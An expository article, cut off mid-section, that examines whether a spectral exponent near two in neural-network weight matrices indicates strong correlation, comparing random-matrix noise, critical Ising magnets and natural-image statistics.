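# Power-law eigenvalue spectra and correlations across scales: what an exponent near two does and does not show

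## Eigenvalue spectra, power laws and what changes at an exponent of two

A covariance matrix records how a set of measured quantities vary together. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each of the separate patterns that make up this variation, and the full set of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum. In many large data sets, and in the weight matrices of many trained neural networks, the upper end of the spectrum follows a power law, meaning that the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α), where λ is the eigenvalue and α, the spectral exponent, is often close to two. Such tails also occur in physical systems with correlations over all distances, so some researchers take an exponent near two as a sign of strong correlation inside the matrix.

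Martin and Mahoney (2018) brought this reading into machine learning in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. In small, old networks they found spectra that looked mostly like random noise. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large image classifier they examined, the spectra had heavy tails, which they attributed to "correlations arising at all size scales" caused by training. They named the effect heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR). In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) describe α = 2 as a critical value that marks an ideally trained layer, and they attribute the heavy tails to strong correlations among the weights. They report that 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have a fitted α between 2 and 6, and that lower values in that range tend to go with better models. Other work builds on this idea. *HTMuon* (2026) bases a training algorithm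 on the association between a smaller α and a better model. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) links values below two to self-organized criticality, the tendency of some systems to settle at a critical state without outside tuning.

Martin and Mahoney justify their approach by noting that physicists commonly model strongly correlated systems with heavy-tailed distributions. The reverse inference, from a power law to correlation, fails wherever something else can produce the same tail. The physicist Sornette, whose work Martin and Mahoney drew on, called the step from a power law to self-organized criticality "often unwarranted" in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), since many other mechanisms also produce power laws. For spectra in particular, *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) lists multiplicative updates, data with heavy-tailed entries and signals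 with 1/f noise among the possible origins.

### Eigenvalues as variances

Take two stocks whose daily returns each have variance one and whose correlation is 0.8. Their covariance matrix, which is also their correlation matrix because both variances are one, has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 in the other two places. Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, explain that each eigenvalue of such a matrix is the variance of the return on a particular portfolio. If the squared portfolio weights add up to one, the two eigenvalues are 1.8, the variance from holding the stocks in equal amounts, and 0.2, the variance from buying one and selling the same amount of the other. Bouchaud and Potters give Coca-Cola and Pepsi as the typical pair, because a bet on one against the other changes little in value. The eigenvalues add up to 2, the total variance of the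 two stocks. The eigenvalues of any covariance matrix likewise divide the total variance among directions that are uncorrelated with one another.

A weight matrix W is not a covariance matrix and may not be square, so analysts work with W-transpose-W, whose entries are the dot products between the columns of W. If W has columns (3, 4) and (0, 5), each column has squared length 25 and their dot product is 20, so W-transpose-W has 25 on the diagonal and 20 elsewhere. This is the matrix of the two stocks multiplied by 25, and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. Their square roots, about 6.7 and 2.2, are the singular values of W, which are the largest and smallest factors by which W can stretch a vector. The spectrum of a weight matrix means the squared singular values, here 45 and 5. Their sum, 50, equals the sum of the squared entries of W.

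Strong correlation does not by itself produce a power-law spectrum. If 100 stocks all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5. A power-law tail needs many large eigenvalues that decrease gradually in size, and a single influence common to all the variables produces only one large eigenvalue.

### The spectrum of pure noise

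Variables with no correlation and unit variance have a true covariance matrix whose eigenvalues all equal one. Nobody observes the true matrix, though. An estimate from T observations of N variables contains sampling errors, and when N is not small beside T these errors spread the eigenvalues widely. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes the spread. For independent entries of variance one and a ratio q = N/T below one, the density of eigenvalues in a very large matrix is

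ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πqλ), with edges λ± = (1 ± √q)²,

and it is zero outside the edges. Bouchaud and Potters mention 500 stocks over 2,500 trading days as a typical case. Then q is 0.2, and the noise eigenvalues run from 0.31 to 2.09. An analyst who did not know the law would find one portfolio with twice the variance of a single stock and another with less than a third of it, in data without any correlation at all. The same law holds for a weight matrix with random, independent entries, such as a network has before training. There q is the number of columns divided by the number of rows, W-transpose-W needs dividing by the number of rows, and the variance of the entries multiplies both edges.

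The law is useful because its upper edge is sharp. In a finite matrix the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge, but the width of the fluctuations shrinks as N^(−2/3) and is about 0.01 for the 500 stocks. An eigenvalue of 2.2 would lie about nine widths above the edge, which noise of this kind practically never produces, so one of the assumptions must be false. Usually it is independence, and analysts speak of a bulk of noise eigenvalues with a few spikes above it that reflect the structure in the data. But the assumptions also include equal and finite variance, and entries with heavy enough tails can push eigenvalues past the edge without any correlation.

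A spike is a poor guide to how strongly any two variables are correlated. If every pair of the 500 stocks had a correlation of only 0.01, these small correlations would add up to a true top eigenvalue of 5.99. By the formula that Bouchaud and Potters quote, the sample eigenvalue would be near 6.2, three times the upper edge. Structure can also stay hidden, because a true eigenvalue below 1 + √q, here 1.45, does not separate from the bulk.

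The spectra of Martin and Mahoney's large networks did not fit this pattern. They had no visible edge, and so no eigenvalue size that separated noise from signal, which is why Martin and Mahoney turned to power laws.

### One tail, three exponents

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman writes a power law as p(x) = Cx^(−α) for all x above some smallest value x_min. The exponent α must exceed one for the probabilities to add up to one. The curve has the same shape at every scale. In Newman's example, computer files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, and files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte. This ratio corresponds to α = 2, since 2^(−2) is a quarter. In an exponential distribution, the ratio depends on the scale. With density e^(−x), the value 2 is about 37% as common as the value 1, but 20 is only 0.005% as common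 as 10.

Only power laws have this property. If p(bx) = g(b)p(x) for every b, then setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Differentiating the first equation with respect to b and setting b = 1 gives xp′(x) = −αp(x), where α = −p′(1)/p(1). The only solutions are multiples of x^(−α). In practice the property holds only over a limited range, as Sornette stresses for empirical power laws in general, and a matrix with finitely many eigenvalues always has a largest one.

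The same tail can appear in three different plots, each with its own slope. The density falls with exponent α. The fraction of eigenvalues at or above a given size is the integral of the density, (λ/λ_min)^(−(α−1)), so the cumulative exponent is α − 1. For the third plot, rank the n eigenvalues in the tail from the largest down. The eigenvalue of rank k has k eigenvalues at or above it, itself included, which means that

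k/n ≈ (λ_k/λ_min)^(−(α−1)), and therefore λ_k ≈ λ_min (n/k)^(1/(α−1)).

A rank plot is the cumulative plot with its axes swapped, so eigenvalues fall with rank k as k^(−s), where s = 1/(α − 1), or equivalently α = 1 + 1/s. A heavier tail has a smaller α and a larger s.

Authors call all three numbers "the exponent" and use letters for them inconsistently. Newman's α is the density exponent, as is Martin and Mahoney's. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, uses α for the rank exponent and γ for the density exponent. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) also uses α for the rank exponent, but β for the density exponent. Sornette writes the density as x^(−1−μ), so μ is the cumulative exponent. An exponent of 2 read off a rank plot corresponds to a density exponent of 1.5, which describes a very different matrix from a density exponent of 2. The exponent also depends on whether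 it is measured on the eigenvalues of W-transpose-W or on their square roots, the singular values of W. If the eigenvalues have a density exponent of 2, the singular values fall with rank k as k^(−1/2) and have a density exponent of 3.

### What happens at two

At α = 2 the rank exponent is one, and eigenvalues fall as 1/rank, so the second is half the first and the tenth is a tenth of it. This is Zipf's law, which the physicist Felix Auerbach noticed in 1913 in the populations of German cities. Altmann gives the example of Dresden, then the sixth-largest city. By this law Berlin should have had six times Dresden's population, and it had 6.22 times. Exponents near two are not rare. Newman's fits gave a density exponent of 1.94 for American family names, 2.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 2.20 for the words of *Moby Dick* and 2.30 for American cities. According to Newman, most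 of the power laws found in nature have exponents between two and three.

Two is also where the mean gives out. The mean eigenvalue is the integral of λ times the density, which at α = 2 means integrating 1/λ, and the result grows as the logarithm of the range. Fix the smallest eigenvalue at one and let the others follow the rank law exactly. The mean is then about 7.5 for 1,000 eigenvalues, 9.8 for 10,000 and 14.4 for a million. At α = 3 it settles at 2 however many there are. At α = 1.5 it rises in proportion to their number and has already passed 1,600 for 1,000 eigenvalues. (In a correlation matrix the mean eigenvalue is always one, because the diagonal entries are, so there the smallest eigenvalues of the tail have to shrink relative to the mean instead.)

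Martin and Hinrichs give a different reason for calling α = 2 critical. They write that the variance of the eigenvalue distribution is infinite below that value. By Newman's formulas, that variance is already infinite at any α up to 3, whereas the mean diverges only when α falls to 2. The entries of the random matrices with which HT-SR compares trained weights do have a variance that becomes infinite at α = 2. This is consistent with the diverging mean, because the eigenvalues of W-transpose-W add up to the sum of the squared entries of W.

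Every power law has the same shape at all magnifications, but α = 2 is the only exponent at which each factor of ten in eigenvalue size contributes equally to the total variance, so that no size dominates. This property comes closest to the phrase "all scales". At α = 2, eigenvalues between a and 10a contribute in proportion to the integral of λ · λ^(−2) from a to 10a, which is ln 10 for any a. For other exponents, each step up by a factor of ten multiplies the contribution by 10^(2−α), which is a tenth at α = 3 and about 3.2 at α = 1.5.

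A matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues that follow the rank law exactly shows how much this matters. The last three columns give the share of total variance in each group of ranks.

| Spectral exponent α | Cumulative exponent | Rank exponent s | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 11–100 | Ranks 101–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 94% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 39% | 30% | 31% |
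| 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 8% | 22% | 70% |

At α = 2 each group of ranks also spans a factor of ten in eigenvalue size, and the groups hold nearly equal shares of the variance. The first share is somewhat larger because the integral approximates the sum poorly over the first few ranks, and the top eigenvalue alone holds 13%. At α = 1.5 the top ten directions hold almost all the variance, while at α = 3 most of it is in the 900 smallest eigenvalues. Exponents of 1.8 and 2.2 could both be described as near two, yet the share of the top ten drops from 61% to 25% between them, so the accuracy of a fit matters more than the small difference in α suggests. A thousand eigenvalues span a factor of a million at α = 1.5, a factor of a thousand at α = 2 and only about 32 at α = 3, which is too narrow a range to identify a power law easily.

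"Scale" here means the size of an eigenvalue, which need not be a length. When physicists speak of correlations at all scales, they usually mean distances. At a critical point, the correlation length, beyond which correlations decay exponentially, grows without limit. A spectrum contains no distances, and it can follow a power law without any correlations. For example, 1,000 independent variables with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000 have a diagonal covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are those variances, so the spectral exponent is two. Rescaling each variable to unit variance would expose this case, since every eigenvalue would then equal one, but the spectrum would still contain no distances. Randomly rearranging the pixels in a collection of photographs, in the same way for every photograph, moves neighbouring points far apart and makes the pictures look like static, but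 it leaves every eigenvalue of the pixel covariance matrix unchanged.

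## A magnet at its critical temperature

The atoms of a magnet have fixed positions, so we can measure correlation against distance, which a spectrum alone doesn't let us do. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two atoms falls as a power of the distance between them. This produces a power-law spectrum and determines its exponent, which is about 2.14 for a two-dimensional magnet. The tail in this system does come from correlation at every distance, so the interpretation that Martin and Mahoney carried over to neural networks is correct here.

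### The correlation length

Physicists study such magnets with the Ising model, a grid of sites that each carry a spin of +1 or −1. Each pair of neighbouring spins adds −J to the energy if they agree and +J if they differ, where J is positive. A configuration with energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature. At high temperatures the energy hardly affects the probabilities, so the spins are nearly independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Nearly all the spins agree when T is low, and the grid is magnetized. On a large square grid, the transition between the two occurs at T_c = 2J/ln(1 + √2), which is about 2.269J.

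The simplest case is a chain of spins in one dimension. Each link multiplies the correlation by tanh(J/T), so spins r sites apart have a correlation of tanh(J/T)^r. At T = J the factor is 0.76, and spins ten sites apart have a correlation of about 0.07. The correlation can also be written as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length, which is 3.7 sites at T = J. Cooling the chain makes ξ longer, but it stays finite at every temperature above zero, so, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, the chain has no phase transition.

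On a square grid, many paths connect the same two sites. Each path's contribution still shrinks exponentially with its length, but the number of paths grows exponentially with length. Above T_c, the contributions shrink faster than the number of paths grows, so correlations decay exponentially beyond ξ. At T_c, the two exponentials cancel, and correlations decay as a power of the distance. Below T_c, most spins point the same way, but their fluctuations around the average are again correlated only over a finite length.

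The same conclusion follows from scale alone. As the temperature approaches T_c, ξ grows as 1/|T − T_c| in two dimensions. At T_c it is infinite, and the only length left is the grid spacing. Correlations over distances much larger than that spacing then have to follow a power law, because only a power law has the same shape at every scale. For the square grid the distance exponent θ is 1/4, so correlations decay very slowly. Spins 1,000 sites apart have about 32% of the correlation of spins 10 sites apart. With a correlation length of 10 sites, the exponential factor alone would shrink by 43 orders of magnitude over the same range.

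Fluids behave similarly. Stanley (1998) recounts how Andrews found in 1869 that a fluid near its critical point scatters light. Andrews inferred that there were fluctuations of all sizes, some nearly as large as a wavelength of light. He also inferred that the molecules had to be correlated, since independent molecules could not produce such large fluctuations. Fluids and many magnets have the same exponents. Near a critical point, exponents such as θ depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the variables and the range of their interactions, but not on the material's other details. Physicists call this universality, and it is why a calculation for a toy model can apply to a real substance.

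### From distances to eigenvalues

Vinayak, Prosen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral analysis of finite-time correlation matrices near equilibrium phase transitions*, derived the spectrum from the distance exponent θ. Their d-dimensional grid has L sites per side and N = L^d sites in total, and each edge connects to the opposite one so that every site has the same surroundings. The covariance matrix entry for sites n and m is f(n − m), which depends only on their separation and falls as r^(−θ) at large distances r.

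A matrix of this kind has plane waves as its eigenvectors, meaning patterns that rise and fall regularly across the grid. To see this, multiply the matrix by a wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength:

Σ_m f(n − m) e^(ik·m) = e^(ik·n) Σ_r f(r) e^(−ik·r).

The right side is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on n. This number is the eigenvalue λ(k), which equals the Fourier transform of the correlation function.

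In a ring of four spins, for example, neighbours might have a correlation of 0.8 and opposite spins 0.7. The uniform pattern, with all four spins equal, then has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.3. The pattern that alternates in sign from site to site has 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.1, and the two waves that are four sites long have 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 each. The uniform pattern, which is the longest wave, therefore has most of the total variance of 4. When the sample of configurations is limited, the waves only approximate the eigenvectors, but Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, showed that the error in the eigenvalues vanishes as the sample grows.

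For a large grid the sum over sites becomes an integral:

λ(k) ≈ ∫ c r^(−θ) e^(ik·r) d^d r.

Setting u = kr measures distance in units of 1/k. The volume element then contributes a factor k^(−d), the correlation contributes k^θ, and the remaining integral is a constant. The eigenvalue therefore falls as k^(−(d−θ)), provided θ is smaller than d. Roughly, sites within a fraction of a wavelength reinforce one another, and the contributions from more distant sites cancel. If the wavelength doubles in the flat magnet, four times as many sites reinforce one another and their typical correlation is 16% lower, so the eigenvalue rises by a factor of 3.36.

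The last step is to turn wavenumbers into ranks. Only waves that fit a whole number of times into each side of the grid count. In two dimensions their wavenumbers form a regular array of points, and the number of points within a distance k of the origin grows as the area of a disc, k². In d dimensions it grows as k^d. Since longer waves have larger eigenvalues, the rank j of a wave is the number of waves at least as long, and so j ∝ k^d. Substituting this into k^(−(d−θ)) gives

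λ_j ∝ j^(−s), with s = (d − θ)/d, and therefore α = 1 + 1/s = 1 + d/(d − θ).

*Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group* (2020) also derives a power-law spectrum from critical correlations in this way.

### Critical magnets have exponents above two

The formula gives these values for some standard models at their critical points. In the three-state Potts model, each spin takes one of three values instead of two.

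| Model | Dimensions d | Distance exponent θ | Rank exponent s | Spectral exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising | 2 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 2.14 |
| Three-state Potts | 2 | 0.27 | 0.867 | 2.15 |
| Ising | 3 | 1.04 | 0.655 | 2.53 |
| Ising | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |

In four dimensions the exponents take their mean-field values, which come from assuming that each spin responds to the average of all the others, though the exact correlations also include logarithmic factors. None of these critical points has an exponent of exactly two, the value that Martin and Hinrichs call critical. A three-dimensional magnet at its critical temperature has an exponent of 2.53, so "near two" describes two-dimensional magnets better than critical points in general.

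The formula depends only on the ratio θ/d, so an exponent of 2.14 could come from a one-dimensional series with θ = 1/8, a flat grid with θ = 1/4, or a solid with θ = 3/8. Someone who knows α but not the dimension cannot work out how fast correlations fall with distance.

As correlations decay more slowly, θ/d shrinks and α approaches two from above. The pixels of natural photographs come close to this limit. In a stationary system, where variances and correlations are the same everywhere on the grid, decaying correlations cannot bring α below two. As the grid grows, the eigenvalue for any given wavelength and the density of eigenvalues both converge. The mean of that density is the variance of a single spin, which is one at T_c, but the mean would diverge if the exponent were two or below. An exponent below two needs something else, such as a variance that grows without limit. For example,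 the positions of a random walk have eigenvalues that fall as 1/rank², which gives α = 1.5.

The same limit appears in the largest eigenvalue, whose share of the total variance should shrink as N^(s−1), or L^(−θ). In *Renormalization-Group Foundation of Critical Modes in Correlation Matrices*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this share on square grids with 32 to 128 sites per side. It fell as L^(−0.243), close to the predicted L^(−0.25). If α were below two and the variance per spin were fixed, the share would not shrink at all, which can only happen if some correlation persists at any distance.

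### What the simulation found

Vinayak and colleagues tested their formula on a square grid of 36,864 spins, 192 per side. They used the Metropolis method, which picks a site at random and flips its spin if that lowers the energy. Otherwise, the flip is less likely the more it would raise the energy. Their time series had five times as many steps as there were spins, with ten attempted flips per site in each step.

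At a temperature of 2,000J, the eigenvalues followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, with the same edges as for the 500 stocks. At T_c, the spectrum had a clear power-law tail with a rank exponent of 0.850, compared with a predicted 0.875. These correspond to spectral exponents of 2.18 and 2.14. The measured value moved towards the prediction as the grid grew, but Vinayak and colleagues caution that their data do not allow a precise extrapolation.

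They then discarded three quarters of the sites at random and ignored the positions of the rest. The power law persisted, with a rank exponent of 0.838, or α = 2.19. It persisted because long waves extend over dozens of sites and are still recognizable from a quarter of them. The smaller eigenvalues were degraded more and looked rather like noise. The persistence of the power law is encouraging for anyone with incomplete data, such as recordings from a few of the cells in a tissue. It also means that the eigenvalues reflect spatial correlation even when the analyst doesn't know where the sites are.

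The fit covers a narrower range of distances than "all scales" suggests. Vinayak and colleagues fitted the full matrix between ranks 100 and 1,000. By the counting argument above, those ranks correspond to waves between about 34 and 11 sites long, a factor of only three in distance, while the eigenvalues vary by a factor of about seven. In a flat Ising magnet, a tail that spans a factor of ten in eigenvalue size reflects correlations over a factor of 3.7 in distance. A magnet slightly away from T_c, with a long but finite ξ, could produce the same stretch of power law, since its eigenvalues level off only for waves much longer than ξ. The case for criticality in the simulation is strong because Vinayak and colleagues set the temperature to T_c and could predict the exponent, neither of which is true of most data.

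Vinayak and colleagues also examined shorter time series. With fewer time steps than spins, the matrix has many eigenvalues of exactly zero and few others to fit a power law to. To spread out the zeros, they raised the size of every matrix entry to the power 1.001 while keeping its sign. Near T_c the resulting eigenvalues differed strongly from those of pure noise, and for the shorter series some were negative. This method can be used to detect correlation in data too short for a fit, but it does not yield an exponent.

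### Why sums of spins stay non-Gaussian

Slow decay also makes the variance of the total spin grow faster than the number of spins, N. This variance is the sum of every entry in the covariance matrix, or N times the sum of f(r) over all separations. With a finite correlation length, the sum over separations converges, and the variance grows in proportion to N, as it does for independent variables. If correlations fall as r^(−θ) with θ below d, the sum over separations grows as L^(d−θ) and the variance as N^(2−θ/d).

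For the flat Ising magnet at T_c, the variance of the total spin grows as N^1.875. The standard deviation of the average spin therefore shrinks as N^(−1/16), compared with N^(−1/2) for independent spins. Going from 100 to 10,000 spins reduces this standard deviation by 90% if the spins are independent, but by only about 25% at T_c. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix also grows with N, because its eigenvector is the uniform pattern and the variance of the total spin is N times that eigenvalue.

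The central limit theorem states that the sum of many independent variables with finite variance, suitably rescaled, approaches a Gaussian distribution. Its conclusion usually still holds when the correlation length ξ is finite, because one can divide the grid into blocks much larger than ξ whose totals are nearly independent. At T_c this argument fails because no block is larger than ξ. The total magnetization stays non-Gaussian however large the grid is, and on a square grid with connected edges its distribution has two peaks, one for each direction the spins can line up in.

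This is the link between strong correlation and non-Gaussian statistics in the books that Martin and Mahoney cite. Bouchaud and Potters (1999) cover the central limit theorem, correlated variables and random matrices in the opening chapter of *Theory of Financial Risk*, and Sornette approaches the subject from critical phenomena. But strong correlation does not guarantee non-Gaussian statistics. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their sum is also Gaussian, however slowly the correlations decay, and only the growth of its variance is unusual.

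A sum can also be non-Gaussian without being heavy-tailed. Each spin is at most one in magnitude, and the distribution of their total at T_c has thinner tails than a Gaussian. The magnet's spectrum and correlations follow power laws, but the distribution of a single spin does not. Independent variables can also violate the conditions of the central limit theorem if their variance is infinite. A non-Gaussian sum alone therefore does not show which assumption failed, independence or finite variance.

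### Other matrices from the same magnet

A single snapshot of the magnet's spins is a closer counterpart to a weight matrix than a covariance matrix averaged over many observations, because a weight matrix is also a single table of numbers. In *Snapshot Spectrum and Critical Phenomenon for Two-Dimensional Classical Spin Systems*, Imura, Okubo and colleagues (2014) took one snapshot of a square grid, treated the spins as the entries of a matrix M, and computed the eigenvalues of M times its transpose, divided by the number of columns. At T_c they found a power law with α = 2.33, compared with 2.14 for the covariance matrix of the sites.

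Both numbers come from the same correlations. Each entry of the snapshot's product matrix compares two parallel lines of spins, and its typical size falls as r^(−1/4), where r is the distance between the lines. The lines are separated along only one direction, so the relevant dimension is one. Putting d = 1 and θ = 1/4 into the formula gives 7/3, which agrees with the fit. For the three-state Potts model, the formula gives 26/11, or about 2.36, and the simulated spectrum was consistent with that value. The spectral exponent therefore depends on how one arranges the data into a matrix, even for the same magnet at the same temperature.

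Imura and colleagues again fitted a short range, using eigenvalues between 4.08 and 7.12 from a grid with 320 sites per side. The range starts just above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, which is 4 for a square matrix, and on its own is hardly wide enough to distinguish a power law from other curves. Saberi, Saber and Moessner provided better evidence in *Interaction-correlated random matrices* (2025). They made the snapshots symmetric and used grids with up to 4,096 sites per side. From the known behaviour of the magnetization, they argued that the density of eigenvalues should fall with an exponent of 11/3. For squared eigenvalues, which correspond to the spectrum of a weight matrix, the exponent is again 7/3. Their argument also implies that the largest eigenvalue grows as L^0.375, and their simulations gave an exponent of 0.375 ± 0.015 over a sixteenfold range of grid sizes.

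Away from T_c, the power-law tail disappears in both studies. Imura and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues still exceeded the noise edge at T = 10J, where correlations are short, and practically none did at T = 100J. Well below T_c, a single huge eigenvalue reflects the overall magnetization, much as the largest eigenvalue for stocks reflects a common influence, and the density of the others falls exponentially. Correlation is therefore enough to move eigenvalues past the edge, but in these magnets a power law appears only when the correlations have no characteristic length.

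Several later papers use the spectrum to locate critical points without measuring an exponent. *Random matrices theory elucidates the critical nonequilibrium phenomena* (da Silva, 2022) correlates 100 time series of a magnet's total magnetization, each starting from random spins. Below T_c, a gap divided the eigenvalues into two groups, and at high temperature they approached the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Mean-field criticality explained by random matrices theory* (da Silva, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. *A spectral investigation of criticality and crossover effects* (Venites Filho, da Silva and Drugowich de Felicio, 2024) applies it to a model whose spins can also be zero.

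The diagonal entries of these matrices are all one, so the average eigenvalue is one at every temperature. All three papers nevertheless report that it has a minimum at T_c. The minimum appears when the average is taken over the 100 bins of a histogram, and Venites Filho and colleagues confirm that averaging the eigenvalues directly does not reproduce it. The binning therefore creates the minimum, which may still be a practical marker of T_c.

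A system can also be critical without a power-law spectrum. Saberi and colleagues gave each spin an average of ten extra links to randomly chosen spins elsewhere on the grid. At the critical temperature, the spectrum of the snapshots followed the semicircle law, the counterpart of the Marchenko–Pastur law for symmetric random matrices, and had no heavy tail. With these links, correlation no longer falls gradually with distance on the grid. In a four-dimensional magnet, which has the same mean-field exponents, correlation still falls gradually with distance, and the spectrum has a power-law tail with α = 3.

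The tail can vanish even in the ordinary flat magnet at T_c if one measures something other than the spins. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether each pair of neighbouring spins agreed, which gives the local energy. These energies are also correlated at all distances, but their θ is 2, the dimension of the grid, so the formula for α breaks down. The Fourier transform of r^(−2) in two dimensions grows only as the logarithm of the wavelength. The eigenvalues then fall with the logarithm of their rank, which makes the upper tail of their density exponential. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance fell as L^(−2) ln L, as predicted, and a fit without the logarithm was far worse.

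## Natural images and the visual cortex

Photographs of natural scenes have nearly the same spectral exponent as a flat magnet at its critical temperature, and their pixels, like the magnet's spins, are correlated over long distances. A photograph has no temperature or critical point, but objects of many sizes that partly hide one another are enough to produce the exponent. In the visual cortex of mice, the responses of thousands of neurons also have a spectral exponent near two. The usual explanation for the neural exponent is based on the smoothness of the neural code and does not involve distance.

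### The spectrum of a photograph

The power spectrum of an image gives the variance of its brightness at each wavenumber k. Field (1987) found in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* that power falls roughly as 1/k² in photographs of natural scenes. Some authors instead plot the amplitude, the square root of the power, which falls roughly as 1/k, so exponents of one and two can describe the same images.

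Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, took 70 photographs in a New Jersey wood and used the logarithm of the brightness at each pixel. The power fell with spatial frequency k as 1/k^(2−η), where they measured the small correction η as 0.19 ± 0.01. By combining two focal lengths, they covered a factor of about 300 in spatial frequency and more than 30,000 in power. This is far better evidence for a power law than the magnet simulations, where the fit covered a factor of three in distance.

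If the statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the power at each wavenumber is an eigenvalue of the pixel covariance matrix, and wavenumbers convert to ranks as they do for the flat magnet. A power spectrum that falls as k^(−p) therefore has rank exponent s = p/2 and spectral exponent α = 1 + 2/p. If p = 2, then s = 1 and α = 2. For the wood, p is 1.81, so s is about 0.91 and α about 2.10, compared with 2.14 for the flat magnet.

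The distance exponent θ equals η here. Doubling the distance between two pixels lowers their correlation by about 12%, compared with 16% for the magnet. When p is exactly two, the covariance falls logarithmically with distance instead of as a power law, so each doubling subtracts the same amount from it.

Ruderman and Bialek also found the non-Gaussian sums that occur at a critical point. When they averaged the pixels in square blocks of up to 32 by 32, the distribution of the averages kept its shape, with exponential tails, at every block size. Exponential tails have a finite variance, so an average over 1,024 independent pixels with such tails would be very close to Gaussian. The pixels must therefore not be independent, and they compared the images to a thermodynamic system at a critical point.

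The exponents of photographs depend on the scene, whereas a critical point would also lead one to expect universal exponents. In *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001) used 214 photographs from around Bristol, divided by hand into categories such as sky and road. They estimated each category's power spectrum from how the contrast between neighbouring pixels changed as they averaged over larger blocks. The values in the last two columns below are converted from their estimates.

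| Scene | Power exponent p | Rank exponent s | Spectral exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Road surface | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.43 |
| Vegetation | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.11 |
| Man-made objects | 2.3 | 1.15 | 1.87 |

The value for vegetation matches the one for the New Jersey wood. The value for man-made objects is below two, so it can hold only over a limited range of sizes. In *Scene dependence of the non-gaussian scaling properties of natural images*, Nevado, Turiel and Parga (2001) found that the exponents describing how the distribution of contrast changes with scale are not universal either. Most of their images followed the same kind of statistics, but with different parameters.

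### Objects that hide one another

Ruderman (1997) proposed a different explanation in *Origins of Scaling in Natural Images*. An image consists of objects that block the view of whatever is behind them, and if their sizes follow a power law, so does the power spectrum. Lee and colleagues studied a version of this idea called the dead leaves model, which Matheron had introduced in 1968 to analyze materials. The model places discs of random radius at random positions, each behind the earlier ones, until they cover the frame. Each disc has a single random brightness.

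Since the discs have independent brightnesses, two pixels are correlated only if they show the same disc. The covariance at distance x is therefore

C(x) = C₀ P_same(x),

where C₀ is the variance of a pixel and P_same(x) is the probability that both pixels belong to one disc. Long-range correlation means only that some discs are large. The discs do not interact, and no setting of the model corresponds to a temperature that has to take a special value.

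The images look statistically the same at every magnification only if the number of discs of radius r falls as 1/r³. A disc's area grows as r², so the total area of discs with radii between a and 10a is proportional to the integral of r² · r^(−3) over that range, which is ln 10 for any a. Each tenfold range of radii therefore contributes the same area, just as each tenfold range of eigenvalues contributes the same variance at α = 2.

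The law cannot extend to all sizes, because without a smallest radius microscopic discs would cover everything, and without a largest a single disc would usually fill the frame. These limits produce the small correction η, which depends on the ratio of the largest radius to the smallest. With radii from an eighth of a pixel to 2,048 pixels, Lee and colleagues calculated η = 0.14. Simulated images with the same limits gave 0.16, and real photographs gave 0.19, for distances between 2 and 32 pixels. At distances beyond about a tenth of the image width, the photographs departed from the power law, possibly because of the sky.

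The exponent p also depends on the shapes in the image. Cluttered images of ellipses had p close to 1.8, as in images of vegetation, and less cluttered images of squares had p close to 2.3, as in images of man-made objects. In a magnet at its critical point, the distance exponent does not depend on such details.

The model gets its power law by assuming that object sizes follow one, so the sizes still need explaining. Ruderman and Bialek had already given a plausible reason for a broad range of sizes: a scene contains objects at all distances from the viewer, so no angular size should stand out. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001), a reply to Ruderman, argues that the sizes need not follow a power law. In its analysis, a region of constant brightness has a power spectrum that is level at wavelengths much longer than the region and falls as 1/k³ at much shorter ones.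 The slope of the whole image at any frequency is a weighted mean of the slopes of its regions, so it is unsurprising that natural images have slopes between −1.5 and −3, with a mean near −2.

That range corresponds to values of α from 2.33 down to 1.67. The argument explains why a fit to a single photograph tends to give an exponent near two, whatever the sizes of the objects. It explains less well why the spectrum follows a straight line over a factor of 300 in frequency, which still requires regions with a wide range of sizes.

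### What an image loses when its phases are random

An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The phase determines where the crests lie. The power spectrum depends only on the amplitudes, so replacing every phase with a random one gives a new image with exactly the same power spectrum. The average covariance between pixels at a given separation follows from the power spectrum, so it and α are also unchanged. But the new image looks like cloud or smoke and contains no objects.

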